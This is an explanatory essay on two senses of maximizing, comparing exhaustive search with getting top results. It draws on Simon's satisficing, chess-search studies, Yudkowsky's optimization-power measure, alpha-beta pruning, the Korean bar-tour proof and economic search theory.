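# Searching Everything and Reaching the Best: Two Senses of Maximizing

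## The aim, the search and the result: three things called maximizing

To maximize a quantity is to make it as large as possible. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists apply the word to choices, but they use it variously for wanting the best option, examining every option, and getting a result at or near the top of some scale. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

In a simultaneous chess exhibition, one master plays many weaker opponents, walking from board to board while they think. The American social scientist Herbert Simon noted in *From substantive to procedural rationality* that the master takes only a few seconds over each move and usually wins. Suppose the master and one of the amateurs face the same position. The amateur works through ten moves and plays the one that looks best. The master looks at three and plays a stronger move, which the amateur either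 never thought of or looked at and dismissed. Both players wanted the best move, but the master chose better despite searching less.

The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because some people infer that capable AI systems need not push their objectives to extremes, since capable humans search selectively and settle for "good enough". This inference needs a further premise that connects how people search and when they stop to how far the results go.

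### The maximizer of economic theory

Simon spent much of his career on the gap between how economists described choice and how he saw people choosing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced the interest to Milwaukee, where in 1934–35 he studied how the city ran its playgrounds. Two agencies shared the work, and their heads seemed to agree on what the programme was for, yet they argued continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money from one activity to the other until the last dollar brought the same benefit in both. He concluded that they could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of either bought. One manager thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other thought of it as a place where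 children played under adult guidance.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed the abilities that economic theory gave to "economic man". He knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable, well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which of the available actions will take him highest on his preference scale.

Simon put this in symbols. Let A be the set of options open to the chooser, and let V(s) be the value that the chooser places on an outcome s. Let P_a(s) be the probability that option a leads to outcome s. One classical rule then has the chooser work out, for every a in A,

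the sum, over all outcomes s, of P_a(s) × V(s)

and take the option with the largest total. Under a more cautious rule the chooser considers only the worst outcome that each option could bring, and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. V is an example of an *objective*, the quantity by which someone ranks the options. In chess the objective might be the chance of winning.

To apply either rule, the chooser needs the complete list of options, some account of what could follow from each, and a value for every outcome, on a scale that makes any two comparable. Simon saw no evidence that people can or do perform such computations in choices of any complexity. The Milwaukee example shows one obstacle, the lack of a common measure. Another is the number of possibilities. A chess player knows what winning is, but Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position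 can unfold in about 10^24 legal ways. Going through them at a billion a second would take some thirty million years.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's substitute for economic man sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. A person selling a house might decide that $15,000 (in 1955 prices) is satisfactory and accept the first offer of at least that much.

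In 1955 Simon wrote only of "satisfactory" options. In a companion paper of 1956, he used the word *satisficing* for searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. He proposed there that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. The better-known label "bounded rationality" came in 1957, as Competition Policy International notes in its introduction to a reprint of the 1955 paper.

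The same procedure works in chess. The player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, without scoring every position, and then checks the opponent's replies. If one of them spoils the plan, he drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and needed fewer than 100 lines of play in each, compared with the 10^24 that the rules allow. The figure is rough, it comes from only two positions, and Simon was testing his own idea, but the reduction is so large that the roughness hardly matters.

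One objection to a yes-or-no scale is that a rational seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even if both are above the line. Simon answered that the seller often cannot compare the two, because he must accept or refuse the $16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. He also thought the scale could be a fair approximation when extra money beyond some point adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

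A satisficer stops searching at a standard called the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. With experience, this standard rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. The adjustment is necessary because a fixed standard could be so high that nothing meets it or so low that nearly everything does. A standard that adjusts tends to settle where a few options pass. The chooser can also respond to failure by widening the search to add new options. According to Simon, a more persistent organism widens its search more and lowers its standard less.

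Under the right conditions, the results can be as good as any rule could make them. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the odds of future offers. On any day, that price equals what the seller can expect to get if he refuses today's offer and chooses well afterwards. In an invented example, a seller has three days and must sell by the third. Each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000.

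- On day three he takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average.
- On day two he should refuse anything below $15,000. Reaching day two unsold is then worth $16,000 on average.
- On day one he should hold out for at least $16,000, and from the start he can expect about $16,667.

This seller takes the first offer that meets his standard, just as a satisficer does, and no other rule for accepting and refusing offers would bring him more on average. But to set the standard he needs to know virtually the whole probability distribution of future offers, and Simon denied that people usually have that sort of knowledge. Simon's more realistic seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts the price as he goes, without ever calculating a probability.

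Some economists instead treated limited search as a form of optimizing. In 1961 George Stigler analysed the purchase of a second-hand car as a search that the buyer continues until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) call this reading of bounded rationality "optimization under constraints" and report that Simon decried it. In his Nobel lecture, Simon objected that it makes the chooser's task harder, because the chooser must also estimate the costs and benefits of searching. He allowed that steadily adapting aspirations might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing that takes the cost of search into account.

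The quality of the results therefore depends on how high the standard is and which options come up, as well as on the stopping rule. Simon's evidence that people fall short of the best result came from laboratory studies of choice under uncertainty. In one study he described, subjects saw a random sequence of 70% Xs and 30% Os and were rewarded each time they guessed the next symbol correctly. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did that. People looked for patterns and guessed X about as often as it occurred, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

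Results like this matter because defenders of the classical theory claimed only that people choose *as if* they had done the sums, not that they actually do them. In his Nobel lecture, Simon used other experiments and a study of who buys flood insurance to argue that even this weaker claim is false. He therefore made two separate claims: that people do not follow the maximizer's procedure, and that they often do not get the maximizer's results.

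### Taking the package apart

Simon (1978) wrote in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* that the rational man of economics "will settle for nothing less than the best", which describes an aim. Simon's 1955 paper adds a procedure: in most of the classical models, the chooser evaluates all the alternatives before picking one. Because economic man has the knowledge he needs and makes no mistakes in calculating, he also gets the best option, so there is little need for separate words for what he wants, what he does and what he ends up with.

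Ordinary choosers do need them. Simon's satisficer gives up both the wish for the best and the comparison of all the options, but a chooser can give up one and keep the other. Psychologists have since built models that treat a chooser's goal and search strategy separately.

A *maximizing aim* is wanting the best option rather than one that is good enough, whatever the chooser then does or achieves. *Exhaustive search* examines every option before choosing, whereas *selective search* examines only some, which the chooser picks by knowledge or by rule. *Outcome maximization* means reliably ending with options that score near the top on the objective, by whatever procedure. A lottery win doesn't qualify, because buying tickets is not a reliable way to get rich.

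The first three cases below each have one of these features without the other two.

| Case | Maximizing aim | Exhaustive search | Outcome maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur wants the best chess move, works through ten and misses it | Yes | No | No |
| An official has to read every tender, then signs any one that meets the specification, whatever its price | No | Yes | No |
| A chess player looking for a good move sees a forced mate and plays it at once | No | No | Yes |
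| A subject tries to guess the next X or O correctly as often as possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dietician computes the cheapest adequate diet by the simplex method | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person who may take either a quarter or a dime takes the quarter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Simon's own example, a chess player who finds a forced mate does not usually worry about whether there is another. If the objective is to win, the first forced mate is as good as any other, so the player loses nothing by stopping the search there.

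In the diet problem, also from Simon, the goal is to find the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. The possible diets form a many-sided solid, and the simplex method moves from one corner to a cheaper neighbouring corner until no neighbour is cheaper. Because the costs and nutritional requirements are all linear, the corner where the method stops is the cheapest diet. The dietician therefore gets a provably best answer without looking at most of the alternatives. In the guessing experiment, by contrast, people have only two symbols to choose from and can see both, yet they still do worse than they could.

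Simon's 1955 notation provides most of what is needed to explain why a short search can do well and a full one badly. Besides the set A of options open to the chooser, he defined a smaller set of options that the chooser considers. An *option generator* is whatever produces that smaller set, such as an estate agent's list, a chess player's trained intuition or a neural network. *Evaluation* is the estimate of how good an option is, and it may be wrong. Simon's chess example allows for such errors. Given best play by both sides, every position is won, lost or drawn, whether or not the players can tell which. The player has only an impression that some positions are clearly won, some clearly lost, and many somewhere in between.

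The amateur who considers ten moves may leave out the strongest one, or include it and think it looks bad. Considering two more helps only if one of them is the strong move and the amateur can recognise it. The master needs only three because one of them is strong and the master can tell which. Simon's explanation was that the master has seen a great many positions, and that familiar patterns in a new one quickly bring to mind what is worth knowing about it.

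## How to measure search and how to measure results

In the chess example, the amateur searches more and the master plays the better move. Which of them maximizes depends on whether we measure search, by the number of moves considered, or results, by the quality of the move played. There are several ways to measure each, and they can lead to quite different conclusions.

### Counting what a chooser examines

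In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, the psychologist Gobet (1998) gave 48 Swiss chess players the same middle-game position and up to half an hour to find White's best move. They had to think aloud and could not touch the pieces. He transcribed the tapes, drew each player's analysis as a branching tree, and took his counts from the trees.

One of them, a strong amateur aged 24, took 13 minutes. He analysed eight moves that White could play at once, and mentioned 52 positions while following them up. His longest lines ran to nine plies, a ply being one move by one side. Time, number of first moves considered, total positions and depth are four common measures of search.

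Different measures of search can lead to different conclusions. The masters in Gobet's study considered about half as many first moves as the players two classes below them but examined about as many positions, so they searched less only if search is measured by first moves.

Average search depth can differ even for the same analysis, depending on how it is calculated. Gobet split the amateur's analysis into 12 stretches, took the longest line in each and averaged their lengths, which gives 3.7 plies. He reports that the psychologist Dennis Holding estimated average depth for some older chess data by dividing the number of positions by the number of stretches. That method gives 4.3 for the amateur.

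Time is easy to record but hard to interpret as a measure of search, because it includes other activities. One player, for example, spent his first two minutes describing the position before he analysed a single move.

A fifth measure is the share of the option set that the chooser covers. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied planning with a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. A player who considers three of the 36 possible first moves has covered a twelfth of those moves, but practically none of the game's 1.2 × 10^16 or so unfinished positions.

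Outside games, it is often unclear which options to count when calculating the share someone has searched. A buyer who visits all five houses on an estate agent's list has searched the whole list but very little of the market.

### Search that nobody sees

Thinking aloud captures only what people notice and bother to say, and the researcher must then decide what counts. The 24-year-old first thought of a knight move and said he would check it later. He never analysed it as a first move, so it is not among the eight. Gobet repeats a warning from Adriaan de Groot, who ran the original experiment in the 1940s, that there is no sharp line between listing possible moves and starting to search them.

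People also say they are searching when they hardly are. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, showed chess experts a position with a familiar way to force mate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar mate said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares relevant to the mate they had already found. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found eye-movement evidence for the same bias.

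An eye tracker provides a check on what people say. It records where they look and for how long, but not what they are thinking. A player who stares at a square may be planning to move there, worrying that the opponent will, or imagining the board four moves later.

Another method is to infer the search from the choices. Van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a program that plays their game roughly as people do. It scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, follows up the continuations that look best so far, drops the ones that score badly, and sometimes overlooks a pattern at random. For each participant, the researchers adjusted the program's settings until its moves matched that person's as closely as possible. They then took the person's planning depth to be the length of the line of best moves for both sides in the program's tree of continuations.

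The fitted program correctly predicted about 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares they looked at matched the squares the program examined fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.54.

The estimated depth was four to six moves, which is more than the players reported. Part of the excess may come from the program's stopping rule. The program stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. The estimates fell when the researchers added a rule for stopping early, but the right threshold for stopping can't be determined from people's moves alone. Estimated depth still grew with expertise across a range of thresholds. The estimates are therefore better for comparing players than for measuring how far ahead anyone looks.

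A log can record every position that a computer player evaluates. Researchers still have to choose whether to count search steps or positions, because a single step may add several positions to the tree. The time a program takes can also be a misleading measure of search. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave their computer opponents an artificial thinking time that grew with the number of search steps, so that the opponents would play faster in easy positions than in hard ones.

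None of these methods captures work done before the choice begins. A reader who finds a passage through a book's index may open only two pages, but the indexer had to read the whole book. A chess player's years of practice and a program's training also come before the choice. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers had to build it only once, but the machine has to work on each game separately. The amount of search behind one of its moves therefore depends on whether the count starts with the move or with the programming.

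### Scoring what a chooser gets

The simplest measure of results is rank, the chosen option's place when the whole set is ordered from best to worst. Gobet ranked the moves in his chess position coarsely, from 5 for a winning move to 0 for a losing one, based on De Groot's analysis and his own. The 24-year-old finally chose a pawn move that scored 1. The winning move, a bishop capture, was not among the eight candidate moves he considered, so searching those eight more deeply could not have found it.

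Rank doesn't show how far apart the options are. Suppose a house seller gets offers of $15,000, $17,900 and $18,000 and takes the second-best. He loses $100. If the middle offer had been $15,100, taking it would have cost him $2,900.

The shortfall from the best known option shows this difference, but calculating it requires values on a scale, not just an ordering. It also depends on how good the best known option is. For positions in their game, van Opheusden and colleagues could work out whether perfect play leads to a win, a loss or a draw, so they could tell for certain when a move threw away a win. In most chess positions, an analyst can only compare a move with the best one that any person or program has found so far.

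In competitive games, one can count wins instead of evaluating individual moves, but a win rate depends on the opponents. In one of their experiments, van Opheusden and colleagues moved participants up a level after a win and down a level after a loss. This pushes win rates towards one half, except for players too strong or too weak for the range of opponents.

The Elo system corrects for the opposition by rating players on their results against others who also have ratings. In its common form, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

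1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. Over five sessions, van Opheusden and colleagues' participants gained about 90 points, so by the end they could expect to score about 63% against their earlier selves.

A rating measures a player's skill only relative to the other players in the pool. Bilalić and colleagues describe a chess scale with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, but a rating of 1500 in another game may not indicate the same skill. Ratings also summarise many games, so they are a poor guide to any single choice. In Gobet's position, ratings accounted for only 29% of the variation in move quality.

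Van Opheusden and colleagues measured both search and results, and in one experiment they gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, the players' estimated search depth rose, but their playing strength, measured by Elo, did not improve. The fitted model suggests that players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. Without both measures, the researchers might have concluded from depth that the extra time helped, or from Elo that the players did not use it.

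### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of results that does not depend on the kind of objective. Take the outcome that the chooser reached, count all the possible outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total number of possible outcomes. The *optimization power*, in bits, is

−log2(fraction of outcomes at least as good).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates this with the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is −log2(1/4) = 2 bits. Each further bit halves the fraction, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least this well without the chooser's efforts.

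A lucky result can therefore score highly. Someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery gets about 20 bits. To allow for luck, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also defines an action's score as the average score of the outcomes it might bring. If the only outcomes are winning and losing, and the default is to hold one ticket, losing scores zero because every outcome is at least as good as losing. Buying the ticket scores 20 bits times one in a million, or about 0.00002 bits. This average fits outcome maximization better, because outcome maximization has to be reliable.

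In the discussion below *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader objected that the formula omits the number of trials. The formula therefore can't be used to judge efficiency, but the omission is appropriate for a measure of results, which should give the same score however the chooser reached the result.

Another reader compared two tasks, each requiring a string of ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings out of 2^10,000,000 qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce one. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, though most people would find the task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because the reader can see the short program that solves it. For someone trying strings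 at random, it would be the harder of the two. Bits measure how rare a result is under the baseline, and a rare result can be easy to get for anyone who knows a method for producing it.

They also do not measure how much the result matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed and is equally likely to be in either position. Ensuring that it is in the position that saves the world scores only one bit.

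The formula uses only an ordering, so it has the same weakness as rank. A second place nearly as good as first scores the same as one barely better than last. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two ways to account for the size of the differences but finds neither satisfactory. In one, doubling every value doubles the score, even though this changes no choices.

### The objective, the option set and the baseline

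Any score for results depends on the objective, the set of options and the basis for comparison. If one of these changes, the score can change even if the chooser does the same thing.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times. If the objective is "to produce exactly this sequence", the result has a probability of one in 2^30 and scores 30 bits. But any sequence would score the same if the objective were chosen afterwards. To guard against this, Yudkowsky proposes that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should save more bits in predicting the rest of its behaviour than it takes to state the claim. For a study, a simpler rule is to fix the objective before looking at the results.

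Adding options that nobody would choose also raises the score. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits. Adding eight terrible outcomes puts it among the top two of sixteen, which raises its score to 3 bits.

The baseline is often the hardest of the three to settle. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If the baseline accounts for the surroundings, getting the same taco scores more bits in the desert. But then someone has to work out how likely a taco was in each place, which the commenter thought was most of the problem.

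Yudkowsky notes that people often take their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to a human, though a chimpanzee might find it very hard. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress, since they gave machines no credit for anything below the level of an ordinary person.

Measures that combine cost with success have the same problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

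log10(cost of reaching the goal by blind search / cost to the agent of reaching it).

A score of 1 means that the agent reaches the goal using a tenth of the resources that blind search needs, and a score of 2 means a hundredth. They estimate that even simple organisms, such as amoebae following a chemical trail, are at least two hundred times as efficient as a random walk. They warn that the measure is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. If the blind searcher tries moves that are physically impossible for the organism, the organism will look cleverer than it is.

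### Three good ideas or 399 random draws

An invented example shows how different amounts of search can lead to the same result. Suppose a searcher draws n options at random from a very large set ranked by one objective and keeps the best. The draws fall at random along a line from worst to best and cut it into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The best draw is one gap from the top, so on average it lies 1/(n + 1) of the way down the ranking. The best of three draws lies on average a quarter of the way down.

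A chooser with a good option generator might draw ideas at random from only the top 1% of options. If this chooser considers three ideas and picks the best, the pick will on average rank a quarter of the way down that 1%, which puts it in the top 0.25% of all options, or 1 in 400. The best of n random draws from all the options ranks on average at 1 in n + 1, so a random searcher needs 399 draws to do as well.

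The selective chooser examined 3 options and the random searcher examined 399, but both score about 8.6 bits, which is −log2(1/400). Reporting only the bits would hide this difference in search, while reporting only the number of options considered would make the random searcher look 133 times as much of a maximizer.

The 8.6-bit figure is relative to a baseline of a single random draw from the whole set. The table scores an option exactly at the top 0.25% mark against other baselines.

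| Baseline | Chance that the baseline does at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw from all the options | 0.25% | 8.6 |
| Best of 3 random draws from all the options | 0.75% | 7.1 |
| One of the selective chooser's own ideas | 25% | 2.0 |
| Best of 399 random draws from all the options | 63% | 0.7 |

The drop from 8.6 bits to 2.0 is the generator's contribution. Having ideas only from the top 1% accounts for about 6.6 bits, and picking the best of three accounts for the other 2. If the generator came from years of practice, most of this chooser's result comes from that practice, which a count of options at the moment of choice leaves out.

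Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula gives a similar result. To find an option in the top 0.25%, a random searcher needs 400 draws on average and the selective chooser needs 4. The ratio of draws is 100, so the search efficiency is 2.

The two choosers' results match on average but are distributed differently. The selective chooser never ends outside the top 1%, while the random searcher does about 2% of the time. But the random searcher has a 33% chance of reaching the top 0.1%, compared with 27% for the selective chooser. A measure such as KL divergence can pick up such differences because it compares the whole distribution of results with the baseline's.

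The example also assumes that both choosers recognise the best option they have drawn. A random searcher who misjudges options has 399 chances to mistake a bad option for a good one.

### A checklist for reading a study

- What is the objective, and did the researchers fix it before they saw the results?
- What counts as one option (a first move, a whole line of play, a house on an agent's list), and who drew up the set?
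- If the study measures search, does the number come from what people said, where they looked, a fitted model or a log? When does the count begin, and what earlier learning does it leave out?
- If the study measures results, what is the baseline, and would another reasonable baseline change the conclusion?
- Which did the researchers measure, search or results? Did they measure the other at all, for the same people making the same choices?

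## When less search loses nothing, and when it does

Choosers can sometimes be certain they have the best option after examining only a few, because what they already know rules out the rest. A tenant who cares only about rent, and has found a flat for $900 a month, can skip every advertisement headed "from $1,000". Others stop without that certainty because another look is unlikely to be worth the effort, and some stop early and miss a better option.

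### Rejecting a move without knowing its value

A simple chess program looks a fixed number of plies ahead and scores the positions it reaches. It assumes that the player will choose the moves that lead to the highest score and the opponent will choose the replies that lead to the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, scores every final position when carried out in full.

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same answer as a full search while examining fewer positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) demonstrates it on a game in which the player has two moves, here called A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The final positions after A score 3 and 6. After B, the first scores 2, and the program never reads the score of the second.

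1. The program reads the 3. The opponent can choose this reply, so A is worth at most 3.
2. It reads the 6. The opponent would rather allow 3 than 6, so A is worth exactly 3.
3. It reads the 2. The opponent can hold the player to 2 after B, so B is worth at most 2.
4. A is already worth more than that, so the program drops B without reading the last score.

If the unread score were 100, the opponent would choose the 2. If it were −50, B would be even worse. Move A is better in either case, so the program can reject B without working out its exact value. The search updates two bounds as it runs. Alpha is the score the player can already be sure of getting, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold the player to. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025) specifies what a pruned search must return. If the true value lies between the two bounds, the search must return it exactly.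 If the value lies outside them, a limit on the correct side is enough.

The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much this can save. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) restates their result. If every position offers w moves and the program looks d plies ahead, then at best it reads

w^⌊d/2⌋ + w^⌈d/2⌉ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean half of d, rounded down and rounded up. For the tiny game this gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. With 35 moves per position, a typical figure for chess, and 4 plies, it gives 2,449. A full search would read 35^4, or 1,500,625, and arrive at the same answer.

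The formula has two parts because the program has to prove two things. To show that the player can get at least a certain score, it needs to check only one good move at each of the player's turns, but all 35 replies. That takes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 final positions. To show that the player can't get more, it must check all 35 of the player's moves at each turn, but only one good reply to each. That takes another 1,225. The position at the end of best play by both sides belongs to both proofs, so the formula subtracts one. On a tree of this regular shape, no method can be sure of the value by checking fewer final positions.

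The program achieves this saving only if it tries the best move first in every position. A poor first guess makes the search slower but doesn't change the answer. If the program tries B first in the tiny game, it has to read all four scores, but it still chooses A.

Programs can find a good order without knowing the best moves in advance. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that came out best in the previous round. With perfect ordering, the three shallower searches would add 1,363 final positions to the 2,449, and the total would still be tiny compared with 1.5 million.

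Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello, ordered their moves. They looked at positions where the program skipped the remaining moves. When the program had searched the position deeply, the first move it tried was enough to justify this more than 90% of the time. Near the ends of lines, where no earlier search could guide the order, the figure was roughly 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello.

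Plaat and colleagues also cite reports that four chess programs built search trees between 1.2 and 2.2 times the supposed minimum size. But they argue that this minimum is too high for real games. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, which a program needs to search only once. And if two replies refute a move, one may be much quicker to check than the other.

"The same answer" means the answer a full search would give at the same depth with the same scores. Each score is an estimate unless the game has ended, so a program that searches four plies ahead can miss a mate on the fifth, with or without pruning. Pruning lets the program search deeper in the same time, up to twice as deep in the best case, which made early chess programs much stronger.

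### The shortest walk round 81,998 bars

*Branch and bound* uses the same reasoning without an opponent. One of its best-known applications is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every stop once. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. This is about right for a computer that checks every route, since there are roughly 2.6 × 10^19 round trips through 22 cities, and checking a billion a second would take about 800 years.

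Mathematicians at Waterloo and elsewhere have nevertheless found a shortest possible walking route round 81,998 South Korean bars, and proved that it is one. The number of possible routes is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. Their method works like this:

1. Find a good route by any means available. Only a shorter one is now of interest.
2. Split all the possible routes into two groups, such as those that use a particular link between two bars and those that do not.
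3. For each group, calculate a length that none of its routes can beat.
4. If that length is no shorter than the best route so far, discard the whole group. Otherwise, split the group again.

When no groups are left, the best route found so far is the shortest possible.

Step 3 needs a bound that covers a huge number of routes at once. A crude one is half the total length of the two shortest links at every stop. No route can be shorter than this, because every route uses two links at each stop and each link joins two stops. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes a method that gives a much tighter bound. It allows a route to use fractions of links, as long as the fractions at each stop add up to two and certain other rules hold. Every real route obeys these rules, so the shortest fractional route can't be longer than the shortest real one. Adding more such rules raises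 the bound.

*Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) explains that Concorde, the program that does this work, discards a group of routes only when the bounds prove that it cannot contain a shorter one. An estate agent's client who skips a street because it looks dull has no proof that a better home isn't there.

Finding the Korean route took far less work than proving that it was the best. On 10 December 2024, the Waterloo team sent the table of walking times to Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University in Denmark. An hour later he reported a route of 15,399,990 seconds, and the next day one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. His program searches for good routes but doesn't guarantee the best. The proof split the routes into 2,121 subproblems, took until March 2025, and used an estimated 44 years of processor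 time, spread over many machines. It confirmed that Helsgaun's second route was the shortest.

Even the route found after an hour of searching was just 0.09% longer than the shortest one, which adds less than four hours to a 178-day walk. Someone who only wanted to walk the route could have stopped searching there, but would not have known how little time a better one could save.

The difficulty of the proof is hard to predict from the number of stops. An earlier tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States needed 830,505 subproblems and about 231 years of processor time. The team changed its methods to keep the Korean search small, but asks whether it was just lucky. In 2005–06, Concorde solved the largest instance in the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, a problem from chip design. For a still unsolved tour of the whole world, the University of Waterloo can guarantee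 only that the best known route is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest.

### Stopping when another look costs too much

Most people making a choice have neither a proof nor 44 years of processor time, so they have to weigh the time, effort and money another look would take against what they might gain. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and their usual solution is a *reservation value*, the lowest value worth accepting instead of searching further. John McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970) applied the idea to an unemployed worker deciding which wage to accept.

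Suppose that each option has a value between 0 and 1, that all values in this range are equally likely, and that each look costs c in the same units. The chooser has found an option worth r. Is it worth looking once more? If the next option is worth less than r, the chooser keeps the old one and has gained nothing. If it is worth v, which is more than r, the gain is v − r. There is a probability of 1 − r that the new option is better, and in that case it is better by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore

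(1 − r) × (1 − r)/2 = (1 − r)²/2.

Another look is worthwhile as long as this is more than c. The two are equal when

r = 1 − √(2c).

If each look subtracts 0.02 from the chooser's payoff, the reservation value is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. One option in five is at least that good, so the chooser needs five looks on average, which subtract 0.10 in total. Accepted options are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, so their average value is 0.9 and the average net payoff is 0.8.

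The chooser nets exactly the reservation value because, at that value, having the option in hand is worth the same as starting the search afresh. The house seller with three days lowered his price as his deadline approached, but this chooser has no deadline, so the chooser's prospects and standard stay the same after every failure. Being able to go back to an earlier option makes no difference, because anything rejected once is still too low.

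The economist Martin Weitzman extended the idea in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) to options that differ in what they cost to examine and what they might be worth. He treated the options as closed boxes, each with a reservation value, which is the value of a prize already in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost. The chooser opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

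This order can put long shots first. Suppose two boxes each cost 0.02 to open. The first holds a prize somewhere between 0 and 1, as above, so its reservation value is 0.8. The second has a 10% chance of holding 1.5 and is otherwise empty, so its reservation value is 1.3, because 0.1 × (1.5 − 1.3) = 0.02. The second box's average prize is only 0.15, against 0.5 for the first, yet the chooser should open it first. If it holds the prize, the chooser can stop without opening the other.

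A person who follows such a rule looks like a satisficer, as the house seller did. But if she knows the odds and the costs, she maximizes, on average, the value of what she gets minus the cost of finding it. She could have raised the value itself by looking for longer, so she does not maximize that.

### How high the standard is

The next table uses the same options and the same cost of 0.02 per look, but varies the standard. The last column gives the optimization power of an option whose value equals the average accepted value, measured relative to one random draw.

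| Standard | Average looks | Average value accepted | Value minus cost | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 | 7.6 |

All five choosers take the first option that is good enough. The one with a standard of 0.5 gets fairly ordinary options, while the one with a standard of 0.99 always gets one in the top 1%. Calling them all satisficers describes how they stop searching, but not how extreme their results are. To know that, we need to know the standard and the range of options.

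Which standard is worth having depends on the cost of each look. At 0.02 a look, holding out for 0.99 takes more searching than the better option is worth. If the cost falls a hundredfold, to 0.0002, the reservation value rises from 0.8 to 0.98. On average, the chooser then takes 50 looks and accepts an option worth 0.99.

A short search can also find the best option if someone else has sorted the options. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (Oliva and Zahn, 2018) analyses shoppers who use the filters and sorting buttons of an online shop. A shopper might hide everything with an average rating below 3, sort the rest by price and take the first item. She has looked at only one product, but it is the cheapest with an acceptable rating. Oliva and Zahn prove that such procedures pick the same item as comparing the whole list would, if the shopper's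 preferences have a suitably simple form.

Their result also covers a feature that the shop does not list. Someone who wants the cheapest quiet fan can sort by price and read the reviews from the top until one seems quiet enough. She really is satisficing on noise, but because the list runs from cheap to expensive, the first fan she accepts is also the cheapest she would accept.

### Is satisficing just maximizing with the costs counted?

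The reservation rule suggests that satisficing may not be an alternative to maximizing. People who settle for good enough may be maximizing something broader that includes their time and trouble. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s.

In *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998), Michael Byron argued that satisficing depends on an optimizing view of rationality instead of replacing it. On this view, settling for less in one matter makes sense only if it serves the chooser's aims as a whole.

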